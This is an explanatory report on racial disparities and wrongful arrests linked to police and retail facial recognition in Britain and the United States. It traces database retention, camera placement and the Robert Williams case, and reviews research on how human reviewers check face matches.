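The High Court ruled in 2012 that police could not keep custody photographs of unconvicted people indefinitely, but forces have kept many of them. One former biometrics commissioner put the number in the national database at "hundreds of thousands". Another, Fraser Sampson, estimated in February 2023 that there were "probably several million" unlawfully held images, according to Computer Weekly. If "several million" means three million, nearly one in five of the database's 16.5 million facial records would be unlawfully held. The Home Office could not give a figure.

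The Scottish commissioner's review found that the database also contains pictures of children, victims and witnesses from England and Wales. Someone who reports a crime can therefore later come up as a possible match in a police search.

Unconvicted people in England and Wales can ask police to delete their photographs, but Wilding and Milmo report that forces receive fewer than 5,300 requests a year. That is less than one for every hundred arrests. Few forces delete the pictures without being asked. Police Scotland does delete photographs of people it arrested who were not convicted, unless they have an earlier conviction. Two people with the same history can therefore face different risks depending on which side of the border they were arrested.

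Police say their old computer systems make staff delete photographs one at a time, and that they don't have enough people to do it. This is a reasonable explanation for the backlog, but it explains less well why forces add new photographs to it each year. In 2022 the National Police Chiefs' Council privately warned forces that the failure to delete was a "challenge" for their use of facial recognition. Police and the Home Office began a national programme on retention in October 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the commissioner's report for the year to March 2024 still found forces keeping and using photographs of people they had never charged.

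Keeping photographs of people who were never convicted can create a racial gap in the database even when the same share of each group is convicted. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100,000 people. Every year, police arrest 500 people from each group who are later convicted, plus 500 from group A and 1,500 from group B who never are. If police delete the photographs of those never convicted, the database gains 500 people from each group a year. If they keep every photograph, it gains 1,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. After ten years, it holds 10,000 people from group A and 20,000 from group B, assuming police never arrest anyone twice.

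Some people whom police release without charge later commit crimes, and an old photograph may help solve them, but that argument would also justify photographing everyone. A past arrest is a poor basis for choosing whom to include in a database if officers arrest some groups on weaker evidence than others.

### Mugshots and driving licences in the United States

American police often search photographs of people they have never arrested. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016), of Georgetown University's law school, estimated in *The Perpetual Line-Up* that law enforcement face recognition networks covered about 117 million American adults, or one in two. At least 26 states let police search driving licence photographs or ask another agency to do so. The researchers proposed a model law to regulate these searches, as *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) notes.

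Garvie and colleagues argued that mugshot databases probably contain a disproportionate number of Black people, because police arrest Black people at higher rates. Licence databases are less skewed, since most adults drive. Searching them spreads the risk of a false match more evenly, but extends it to many more people who have never had contact with police.

Britain has a similar choice. POST reports that police forces were found in 2024 to have searched the passport database, which has pictures of more than 45 million people, nearly three times the number of facial records in the Police National Database. If the software's false matches grow in proportion to the size of the database, searching passports would return nearly three times as many at the same threshold. The people falsely matched would be more representative of the population, though the passport database also leaves out some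 of the poorest people.

The American collections have grown since 2016. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said in 2019 that an FBI unit could search, or ask partners to search, more than 641 million photographs. Many people have several photographs in the collections, so the number of people is far smaller. *American Dragnet* (2022), another Georgetown report, estimated that immigration officers had run face searches on the licence photographs of about one in three US adults.

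Clearview AI gathers its pictures from websites and social media instead of police files. By 2024 the company was advertising a database of more than 50 billion pictures. People can be in it without ever having been arrested, but police still decide whose picture to search for.

### Whom do officers scan by phone?

An officer with a phone app chooses each person to scan. Big Brother Watch (2026) found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four scans by South Wales Police but made up 7% of the population. They were scanned about 4.2 times as often, per head, as everyone else.

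A comparison with arrests is fairer to the police, because officers don't meet a random sample of residents. In the force's 2025 figures, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of phone checks and 11% of arrests. Per arrest, officers still scanned them about two and a half times as often as white people, so arrest patterns explain only part of the gap.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. Cardiff is more diverse than the force's area as a whole, so a team that mostly works in the city centre would scan more people from ethnic minorities. Visitors and people who speak little English may be harder to identify without the app. Officers may also scan the same person several times. But the gap could instead come from officers being readier to doubt a Black or Asian person's word.

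Comparing how often scans find a match may not reveal whether officers scan Black people on weaker grounds. Weaker grounds should lead to fewer scans that identify someone police want, but a match also requires a photograph in the database. Police have photographed a larger share of Black people, so scans of them may find a match more often even when the officer had less reason to scan. A better test would compare, across racial groups, the reasons officers recorded for each scan and how often scans turned up a warrant or a false name.

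Peters reports in *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app to frontline officers* that the two Welsh forces have trained more than 500 officers on the app and used it to identify missing people, unconscious people and the dead. It led to ten arrests in its first few months.

When South Wales and Gwent police launched the app in December 2024, Big Brother Watch objected that each scan would search thousands of unlawfully held photographs. Each check therefore combines both sources of exposure, because an officer chooses whom to scan and the names the app can return depend on earlier arrests.

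London's phone pilot became public in February 2026, when the Green politician Zoë Garbett questioned the mayor, Sadiq Khan. The Metropolitan Police's website still said the force did not use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The pilot was due to last six months, with about 100 devices and a budget of about £763,000. By November, 100 officers were trying the app on the streets.

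Khan said the app would let officers check the identity of people they had stopped without arresting them and taking them to a police station, Computer Weekly reports. Big Brother Watch replies that people in Britain generally don't have to identify themselves to police unless they have broken the law. The app is likely to help people who would otherwise have been arrested and harm those who would otherwise have walked away without giving a name. Whether it helps or harms a group depends on which case is more common, so police would need to record both by ethnicity.

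Other forces are adopting the app. Liberty Investigates reported that Merseyside Police put it on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, and that the force's policy allows a scan only after other reasonable methods of identification have failed. That rule should prevent casual scans if supervisors enforce it. West Yorkshire Police planned to introduce the app in 2026.

### Immigration officers and Mobile Fortify

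US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government collections of about 200 million images, including photographs that border officers took of travellers. According to a government document that 404 Media later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the new photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

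Illinois and Chicago, which sued the federal government in January 2026, said officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. That total has no breakdown by ethnicity. Big Brother Watch says Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used this kind of scan to target ethnic minority communities.

The way officers choose whom to stop probably exposes some groups to more face scans than others. A court order had barred immigration officers around Los Angeles from basing stops solely on apparent ethnicity, language, location or type of work, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court lifted it while the case continued. If officers stop people partly because they look Latino, the people scanned will include Latino citizens as well as immigrants. In one street video from the Chicago area, a young man on a bicycle told officers he was a US citizen but had no identification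 with him, and an officer scanned his face.

A citizen who has never crossed a border may not be in some of these databases, so a scan may be unable to confirm who they are but can still match them to a stranger. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media that ICE treated a match as a "definitive" finding of immigration status and that an officer could set aside a birth certificate that contradicted it.

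### Where do London's live cameras go?

Even if the software is unbiased, the placement of live cameras can affect marginalised communities unequally, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes.

The main evidence for London is a count by Green Party researchers at City Hall. They found that 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas where the Black share of residents was above the city average. These areas included Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40.1% of residents were Black, Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%) and Deptford High Street in Lewisham (34%).

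Half is probably more than chance would produce. A limited number of areas with large Black populations pull up London's average, so fewer than half of its neighbourhoods are likely to be above it. The count is rough because the researchers had to estimate postcodes and wards from police data on boroughs, and Garbett's requests for more precise locations had not succeeded, according to the London Assembly.

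Counting deployments can also mislead, because some scan far more people than others. The 180 deployments in 2024 scanned 891,748 faces, or about 5,000 each. In Westminster, which includes the West End's shops and theatres, 34 deployments in 2025 scanned more than a million people, or about 30,000 each, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Many of those scanned were tourists and commuters. The faces scanned across London may therefore be less skewed towards Black people than the deployments are.

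But people who live near a camera pass it more often than tourists do. A visitor to Covent Garden might be scanned once, while a resident who shops on Deptford High Street each week could be scanned at every deployment there. A fair measure would count how many times a year the cameras scan each person. Police can't easily produce this count, because the system protects people's privacy by deleting their faces if they don't match.

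Garbett's second report, published in February 2026, concluded that police used live cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents. London's deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, replied that the force had suitable controls and published the location, alerts and arrests for each deployment, according to the London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM live facial recognition consultation response*. The reply relied on the National Physical Laboratory's tests to address bias, but those tests measured errors and do not show whether police place the cameras fairly.

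Who is affected by facial recognition depends on the watchlist as well as where the cameras are used. Police have wide discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and can include people with no previous convictions, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Facial recognition software, more accurate, but fair?*. Where police take watchlist pictures from custody photographs, any demographic imbalance in those photographs can affect whom the system looks for in public.

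Camera placement also affects retrospective searches, which start from an image. Amnesty International mapped cameras at New York street junctions and reported in 2022 that areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with more non-white residents had more cameras. Police are therefore more likely to have an image to search with after a crime in those areas.

### Rite Aid's choice of stores

Shops have made similar choices with less public scrutiny. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The company had built a database of tens of thousands of people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. Many of the pictures were poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. When the system alerted staff to a match, they might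 follow the customer, search them or call the police.

The FTC said in its complaint that about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. A store in one of these areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere.

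The software also made thousands of false matches, according to the FTC, and an alert was more likely to be false in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. People in those areas were also more exposed to the software, which compounded the effect of the higher error rate. Over five days, one person's entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

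Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of stores and stopped more than three years earlier. It settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, so no court tested the evidence. The company had installed the system mostly in large cities. This would explain part of the difference, because American cities are more diverse than the suburbs and small towns where it had many other stores. A retailer could also have had more theft in its city stores, but neither reason would have reduced the risk to an innocent customer there.

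### Do the cameras simply follow crime?

The Metropolitan Police says it sends cameras where crime is highest. In June 2026 it announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and said officers could move them as crime patterns changed (*Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). The Home Office also plans to use its 40 new camera vans in high-crime areas.

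The police also cite the benefit to victims. The Metropolitan Police reported that more than a quarter of London's live facial recognition arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. Fixed cameras in Croydon led to more than 100 arrests in three months, a third of them for such offences, according to the force's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. People in areas with a lot of violence have the most to gain if police catch the offenders. A rule that kept cameras out of every area with many Black residents could leave Black victims with less protection.

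Arrest rates give this argument some support. The Green researchers' figures come to about one arrest for every 970 faces scanned in Croydon, compared with one for every 6,800 in Westminster. If police want to find wanted people while scanning as few others as possible, Croydon was the better place to look. But this comparison covers only places where police have put cameras. Areas without cameras have no such arrests to count, even if many wanted people walk through them.

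Crime figures also partly reflect where police have looked. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The recorded crimes clustered in mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, while the estimated users were spread across much of the city. When the researchers fed the police records into software that predicts where crime will happen, it sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

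London police also stop and search ethnic groups at unequal rates, as *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework, with application to racial disproportionality assessment* (2025) found. When a search turns up a knife or drugs, police record a crime. They will therefore record more possession offences in an area with more searches than in one with just as much crime but fewer searches.

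This problem is much smaller for crimes that victims report. Robberies and assaults usually enter the records because somebody called the police, not because an officer was nearby. People who distrust the police call them less often, but that would make crime in heavily policed areas look lower than it is. The police can therefore justify their choice of locations better with reports of robbery and violence than with records of drug or weapon possession.

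A crime map is also an imperfect guide to where live cameras should go, because it shows where offences happen, while the cameras find people wanted for offences they may have committed elsewhere. Most domestic abuse takes place at home, so a high rate of street robbery doesn't make a shopping street an especially good place to find a man wanted for strangling his partner. Cameras at busy stations might work just as well and would scan a wider mix of people, although the trial at London's railway stations led directly to no arrests.

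Local politics, as well as crime, affects where police deploy the cameras. Islington had no deployments in the year that the South West Londoner examined, after its council voted in July 2024 for police to suspend them. A similar motion stalled in neighbouring Hackney, where police used the cameras and 62% of alerts led to an arrest, the highest rate of any borough.

To test the police explanation properly, researchers would compare areas with similar rates of victim-reported crime and similar numbers of passers-by, then check whether those with more Black residents still had more deployments. They would need the exact location of each deployment and the crime figures officers used to choose it. If the gap disappeared, the police would have a good answer to the charge of biased placement, though Black Londoners would still be scanned more. The High Court ruled in 2026 on how much freedom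 police have in choosing locations.

### Do police with facial recognition arrest more unequally?

In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared US police agencies that used facial recognition with agencies that did not, using statistical models to allow for other differences between the places they served. Agencies with the technology had a larger gap between their arrest rates for Black and white people.

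Unequal databases and searches could produce that result. But agencies choose whether to buy facial recognition, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways the models don't account for. A department that favours aggressive patrols might both buy more surveillance technology and arrest more Black people, in which case the gap would exist even without the software.

Facial recognition also can't change total arrests much if few of them begin with a face search. Suppose a department makes 10,000 arrests a year, including 3,000 of Black people, and 100 of the 10,000 begin with a search. Even if all 100 were of Black people and none would have happened otherwise, the searches would have raised arrests of Black people only from 2,900 to 3,000, or by about 3%. A much larger difference between departments in arrests of Black people would have to come mostly from something else.

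Figures from Scotland suggest that such arrests can be rare. Police there ran 3,813 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24 and got 57 leads. Most reported crimes had no image to search. American departments may use the technology more successfully, so the Scottish figures are only a rough guide to the United States.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by following the same departments for several years before and after they began searching, alongside similar departments that never did. They could also compare arrests that began with a match with other arrests for the same offences. Unlike a comparison of whole departments, this would show whether the searches themselves widen the gap.

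## How does a wrong match become a wrongful arrest?

A wrong match leads to a wrongful arrest when police treat a resemblance as an identification and don't look for evidence against it. In most known cases, a simple check, such as comparing the person's height with the suspect's or finding out where they were at the time of the crime, would have cleared them. Journalists and campaigners know of more than a dozen such arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, but nobody knows the true number.

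The best-documented case is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he had nothing to do with. His lawsuit made police emails, sworn testimony and expert reports public, so readers can trace how the mistake passed from one person to the next.

### From a blurred still to a name

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole about $3,800 worth of watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security camera filmed him from above, and his cap hid or shaded much of his face. Five months later, a detective sent three stills to the police department's intelligence unit, which forwarded them to the Michigan State Police for a search.

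*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) reconstructs the search from the records. Williams's lawyers hired King, a face recognition researcher. A state police examiner, Jennifer Coulson, chose one still, cropped it and searched about 49 million photographs, including driving licences, identity cards and arrest pictures. Two algorithms, made by Rank One and NEC, each returned 243 candidates. A search of the FBI's system returned no candidates.

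Each algorithm was set to return either 243 candidates or none, so a long list was not evidence that the thief was on it. Williams came ninth on Rank One's list and did not appear on NEC's. The match was to his expired licence photograph, and neither algorithm returned his current one, which was also in the database. These were reasons to doubt the match, though not strong ones, because software can also miss the right person when the still is poor.

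Coulson then compared the faces by eye. In *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she said she works down a candidate list comparing features such as the eyes, nose, mouth and ears. She usually checks about 25 faces if the probe image is clear and up to 150 if it is poor. She writes a report only when a comparison produces a lead, so no report explains why she passed over the eight pictures that ranked above Williams's. In her report on Williams, she noted several similar features, rated the still "poor" and recorded that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jaw and overall face shape were hidden or unclear.

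A supervisor had to approve the match before it went to Detroit. The supervisor received the two pictures at noon on 11 March 2019 and approved the match at 12:04. Detroit's intelligence unit then passed it to the detective without comparing the faces itself.

The state police report included a warning in bold capitals that the match was a lead, not probable cause for arrest, according to PBS. Probable cause is the level of evidence American police need to arrest someone. But the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the case. So the detective had one name and no indication of how many other people the software had found similar.

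### The line-up and the warrant

Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over the case in May 2019. A salesperson had talked to the thief for about 25 seconds in good light, according to the complaint. Bussa tried to show photographs to the store's employees, but the company didn't want to force its staff to appear in court. So he turned to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video.

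Kovera (2023), a psychologist who also worked for Williams's lawyers, reviewed how Johnston identified Williams in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*. On 30 July, Johnston looked at photographs of Williams and five other men. Police had told her that facial recognition had found a suspect. She compared the photographs with a still from the video and chose Williams after seven minutes. Bussa, who knew which picture was Williams's, stayed in the room while she decided.

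Accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds. In the studies Kovera cites, the cutoff time that best separated accurate from inaccurate choices was never more than 36 seconds. Those studies tested memory, but Johnston was comparing pictures in front of her, so her slowness is weaker evidence of a mistake than an eyewitness's would be.

Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day, reporting that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that Johnston had picked Williams out. According to the ACLU, Bussa did not disclose in the request that Johnston had never seen the thief in person, that the still was dark and blurred, or that the match was to an expired licence. A sergeant in a mostly administrative job approved the request. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate then approved it without seeing the video.

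None of them asked where Williams had been at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit.

### Thirty hours in custody

Detroit tightened its rules before Williams was arrested, but nobody rechecked the leads from earlier searches, so the changes came too late to help him. From April 2019, a second examiner had to review each lead, and from that September, police could no longer use facial recognition for non-violent thefts.

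On 9 January 2020, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent the night on a concrete slab in a crowded cell. The next day, detectives showed him the stills, and he held one up beside his face. KUOW reports that Williams remembers a detective replying, "So I guess the computer got it wrong, too."

The detectives told Williams they had no authority to release him. He left on bail about eight hours later, after roughly 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. The county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, said the case "should not have been issued based on the DPD investigation" and apologised, according to Metro Times. Doctors later diagnosed Williams with post-traumatic stress disorder. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 and accepted new limits on how police use face searches, according to the ACLU's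 *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

### Why a line-up after a search is weak confirmation

A photo line-up tests whether a witness recognises somebody police already suspect. If police suspect an innocent man because of a fingerprint or a number plate, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up. A face search picks out a suspect because he looks like the culprit. In Williams's case, one algorithm had ranked his picture ninth out of 49 million for similarity to the still, while a detective had taken the other faces from a store of saved photographs. A witness who chooses the closest resemblance will therefore tend to choose the software's candidate, even if he is innocent.

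Suppose police hold 1,000 line-ups after face searches, and the suspect is guilty in 200 of them. Witnesses pick out the guilty suspect in 60% of those 200, or 120. In the other 800, they wrongly pick somebody a third of the time, or in about 267.

| Who gets the wrong picks | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six faces equally | 120 | 44 | 73% |
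| The suspect gets three-quarters of them | 120 | 200 | 38% |

In the first row, being picked out raises the chance that a suspect is guilty from 20% to 73%. In the second, it raises the chance to only 38%, so most people picked out are innocent.

Wrong picks are about as common in this example as in a 1981 experiment that Kovera describes. Malpass and Devine staged an act of vandalism during a lecture and later asked students to find the vandal in a line-up that didn't include him. Of the students told that he might be absent, 33% picked somebody, compared with 78% of those whose instructions suggested that he was there.

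A detective told Johnston that the thief might not be among the six photographs, but she already knew that facial recognition had found a suspect. Kovera cites evidence that such a warning works less well once a witness expects to see the culprit. Bussa's presence may also have influenced her. In one of Kovera's experiments, a witness's choice of the suspect was twice as informative when the person running the line-up didn't know who the suspect was. Neither the witnesses nor the people running the line-ups noticed any extra pressure, so a detective's honest belief that he gave no hints is weak evidence that he gave none.

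Police could make the suspect stand out less by taking the other faces in the lineup from the same candidate list. This would help, but even in the first row of the table, about a quarter of the suspects picked out are innocent. Police would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, because a man who only looks like the thief is no more likely than anyone else to have the stolen watches or a phone that was near the shop.

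The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) reports that, after a later wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a face search to a line-up can "taint" the line-up. In all three of the city's known wrongful arrests, police got a warrant using only a face search and a line-up of six photographs, and each time the witness chose the software's candidate.

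### What police missed in other cases

Police arrested Michael Oliver, a 27-year-old Black man, while he was on his way to work in July 2019, the day after Johnston picked out Williams. They accused Oliver of snatching a phone and jailed him for more than two days. The match came from a distorted still that didn't clearly show the culprit's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Oliver's lawsuit also named Bussa as a defendant and ended in a settlement.

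In the third Detroit case, the person who identified the suspect had witnessed the crime. In 2023, the victim of a carjacking picked Porcha Woodruff out of a photo line-up after a search had returned 73 candidates. The woman in the probe image was wearing a hat and looking to the side, and the matching picture of Woodruff was several years old. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, but the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant.

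Police held Woodruff for 11 hours. According to the ACLU, the detective realised the mistake on first seeing her in custody. If police had visited Woodruff before requesting the warrant, they would have seen that she was pregnant, which an old photograph couldn't have shown. Woodruff sued the detective, who argued that the victim's identification had justified the arrest.

Face matching also ignores the rest of the body, so height and weight are useful checks. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure even though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Another man spent a week in jail over a theft in Louisiana even though he was 40 pounds lighter than the thief in the video, according to the Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013,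 Mass and Other States*.

Other people who were wrongly arrested had been far from the crime. In 2023, police arrested Richard Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He told them he had been over 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police rejected his alibi mainly because of the face match. They should have used the alibi to test the match, since a card payment or phone record can often show where somebody was. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined an ACLU lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers who treated candidate matches as grounds for arrest rather than as leads.

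Police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked Angela Lipps to a bank fraud after a face search, although she lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. She spent over five months in jail, most of it in Tennessee awaiting transfer, before bank records helped show that she had been at home. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she has taken legal action over the arrest. A wrong match can keep someone in jail for several months instead of a night if the arrest happens in a different state and nobody checks the evidence until the suspect arrives.

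### Two British cases

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been to the town, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). He waited in a cell for 10 hours before officers from Thames Valley Police questioned him. When he asked them whether the man in the picture looked like him, they laughed at how different the two men looked. Police released him at about two in the morning.

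Choudhury's photograph was in the database because of an earlier mistake. In 2021, he was attacked on a night out, somebody wrongly identified him as a suspect, and police photographed him. They released him without charge but kept the picture, as forces in England and Wales have often done with photographs of unconvicted people.

After Choudhury complained, Thames Valley Police wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the force said the arrest was not racial profiling, because officers had made their own visual assessment first. That assessment gives little reassurance, since the officers who met Choudhury found the lack of resemblance laughable. He has taken legal action.

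South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man they had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. His picture was 32nd on the software's candidate list, so 31 others had ranked as more similar to the suspect, but somebody still chose his. The force apologised for the service he had received.

### Arrests without independent evidence

A January 2025 Washington Post investigation suggests that such failures extend beyond a few careless detectives. The newspaper reviewed records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after face matches without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Many departments had rules against this.

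*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites the investigation as a reason to ban police use of the technology. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In his summary, officers routinely ignored the rules and arrested the most likely match without investigating first.

The investigation gives good evidence that written rules often fail, but it can't show how often, because the 23 departments, which had detailed records available, may not be typical. An arrest without independent evidence can also be of the right person, but it is still risky because police have done nothing to find out whether the match is wrong.

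### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

The United States has no official register of wrongful arrests after face searches. Researchers, campaigners and journalists keep their own counts, mostly from lawsuits and news reports. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026, and CBS News put the number at "over a dozen" that June. Part of any increase in these counts comes from old cases that become public late, such as Dillon's arrest in 2023.

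Most of the people in the March count were Black. In its 2024 brief, the ACLU said the person arrested was Black in nearly every known American lawsuit of this kind. This is strong evidence that the known harm has fallen mainly on Black people, but weak evidence about why. Detroit police ran 70 face searches in the first half of 2020, at least 68 for Black people. If each search were equally likely to lead to a wrongful arrest, three wrongful arrests would all involve Black people about 92% of the time. The three Detroit cases therefore can't show whether the software was worse at telling Black people apart.

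The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known count, because many defendants never learn that police used facial recognition. Those who think a witness identified them have no reason to complain about the software. In October 2024, the Washington Post reported that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches, based on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states.

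Other wrongful arrests stay hidden because the defendant pleads guilty. Most American criminal cases end in a plea, and an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail or avoid risking a longer sentence. The defence may then never examine the match, and the case looks like a success for the police.

The known cases also tend to involve people with unusually good proof of innocence. Woodruff was visibly pregnant, and Dillon said he was hundreds of miles away. A man who was the same height as the suspect and home alone at the time of the crime would find it much harder to prove that he was misidentified.

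Researchers can't turn the count into an error rate either, because nobody knows how many face searches American police run or how many arrests follow. Twelve wrongful arrests would be 1.2% of 1,000 arrests but 0.012% of 100,000. To judge the technology fairly, researchers would also need the error rate for arrests that began in other ways. A study cited by Kovera found that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 79% of the first 200 American convictions overturned by DNA evidence, so misidentification was a serious problem long before police used face searches.

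British figures have similar gaps. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, the month South Wales Police paid damages. Choudhury did not learn that software had picked him out until after he made a complaint. Two lawyers told Wilding they were working on other wrongful arrest claims based on face matches.

### Did the software fail, or did the police?

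Detroit police blamed Williams's arrest on poor investigative work, not on the technology (Wray, 2021, *Detroit sued over facial recognition arrest error*). The police chief at the time, James Craig, called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". On this view, the software worked as intended by suggesting people who looked like the thief, but the detective failed to investigate properly.

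Much of the evidence points to mistakes by the police. In *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023), Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, reviewed the investigation for Williams's side. He found that Bussa had not interviewed Williams before seeking the warrant and had shown a line-up to somebody who wasn't an eyewitness. The mistakes in the other cases were similarly basic. Neither Williams nor the man in South Wales was the software's top match.

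But Tarrant blames the department as well as the detective. Detroit gave new detectives no formal training, had no full policy on face searches and didn't teach officers about the technology's limits. Craig, the police chief, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. This was a rough guess rather than a test result, but if he believed it, he had good reason to insist on strong supporting evidence.

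Good Morning America reported that the department also said it "does not make arrests based solely on facial recognition". The department pointed out that the investigator had reviewed the video, interviewed witnesses and held a line-up. The statement can be literally true of Williams's case, because police had a line-up as well as the search. But the case also shows why a rule against relying "solely" on a match protects people so little. Johnston had compared Williams with the same poor footage that produced the match, so she added almost no independent evidence. Detroit has since barred arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

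The police view is also incomplete because the search created the suspicion. Nothing else connected Williams to the theft, so without a search of 49 million photographs, detectives would have had no reason to investigate him. Unlike most other leads, a face search also makes the usual next step, a line-up, less reliable. And if the software returns more false matches for one group, police who are equally careless with every group will still wrongly arrest more people from that one.

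Better investigation would prevent more wrongful arrests than better software alone. When the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, a search that always returns a list of candidates can return only innocent people, and more accurate software may find more convincing lookalikes.

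## Does human review catch the errors?

People who review face matches catch some of the software's mistakes but miss many, and they are more likely to accept a match when they know the software proposed it. Specialist examiners do much better than students or passport officers. In 2026, inspectors and auditors in Britain and New York found that supervisors did not review some police searches and that some officers acted on matches without checking them enough.

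Police and governments rely heavily on human review to answer findings of bias. After tests found large racial gaps in the false matches from Britain's police database, the Home Office wrote in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public". The tests measured only the software, so they did not show whether those practices catch its errors.

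### Picking a stranger from a candidate list

Most people can recognise a friend in a poor photograph, which probably makes them too confident about recognising strangers. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked volunteers to sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities into one pile for each person. Nearly all the Dutch volunteers, who knew the faces, made two piles, while British volunteers, who didn't know them, typically made seven or eight.

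A candidate list is harder still to review, because the software fills it with the faces most like the one in the probe image. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. Volunteers compared a photograph with the candidates the software had found in a large database of passport pictures and decided whether any showed the same person. They were wrong more than half the time with adults' faces and more than 60% of the time with children's.

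The researchers then compared students with passport officers who used the system in their daily work. The officers did no better than the students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points but were still wrong on roughly three lists out of ten.

An earlier test gave similar results for simpler comparisons. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy wasn't related to how long they had done the job.

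Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the benefit of accurate software. If the software lists the right person in 99% of searches but the operator recognises that person only half the time, police identify the right person in about 50% of searches. A force that reported only the software's hit rate would greatly overstate how often its searches succeed.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to police work. Passport photographs are much clearer than CCTV stills, so police operators often have a harder task. But they can also take longer than a volunteer and can decline to name anybody.

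### What happens when the software suggests an answer

Reviewers seldom start with an open mind, because they see only candidates that the software found similar. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of a suggested answer. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of photographs were to show the same person. Some saw a decision of "same" or "different" supposedly from a computer, some saw one supposedly from a human, and others saw none.

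The suggested answer moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. It changed how much resemblance they required to call a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A person who sees the answer "same" will accept a weaker resemblance, which helps when the software is right and does harm when it's wrong.

Volunteers said they trusted computers more than people to identify faces, but decisions from either source influenced them equally. Many police forces have a second person check the first person's work. If the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already found a match, the colleague's opinion can sway them as much as a computer match.

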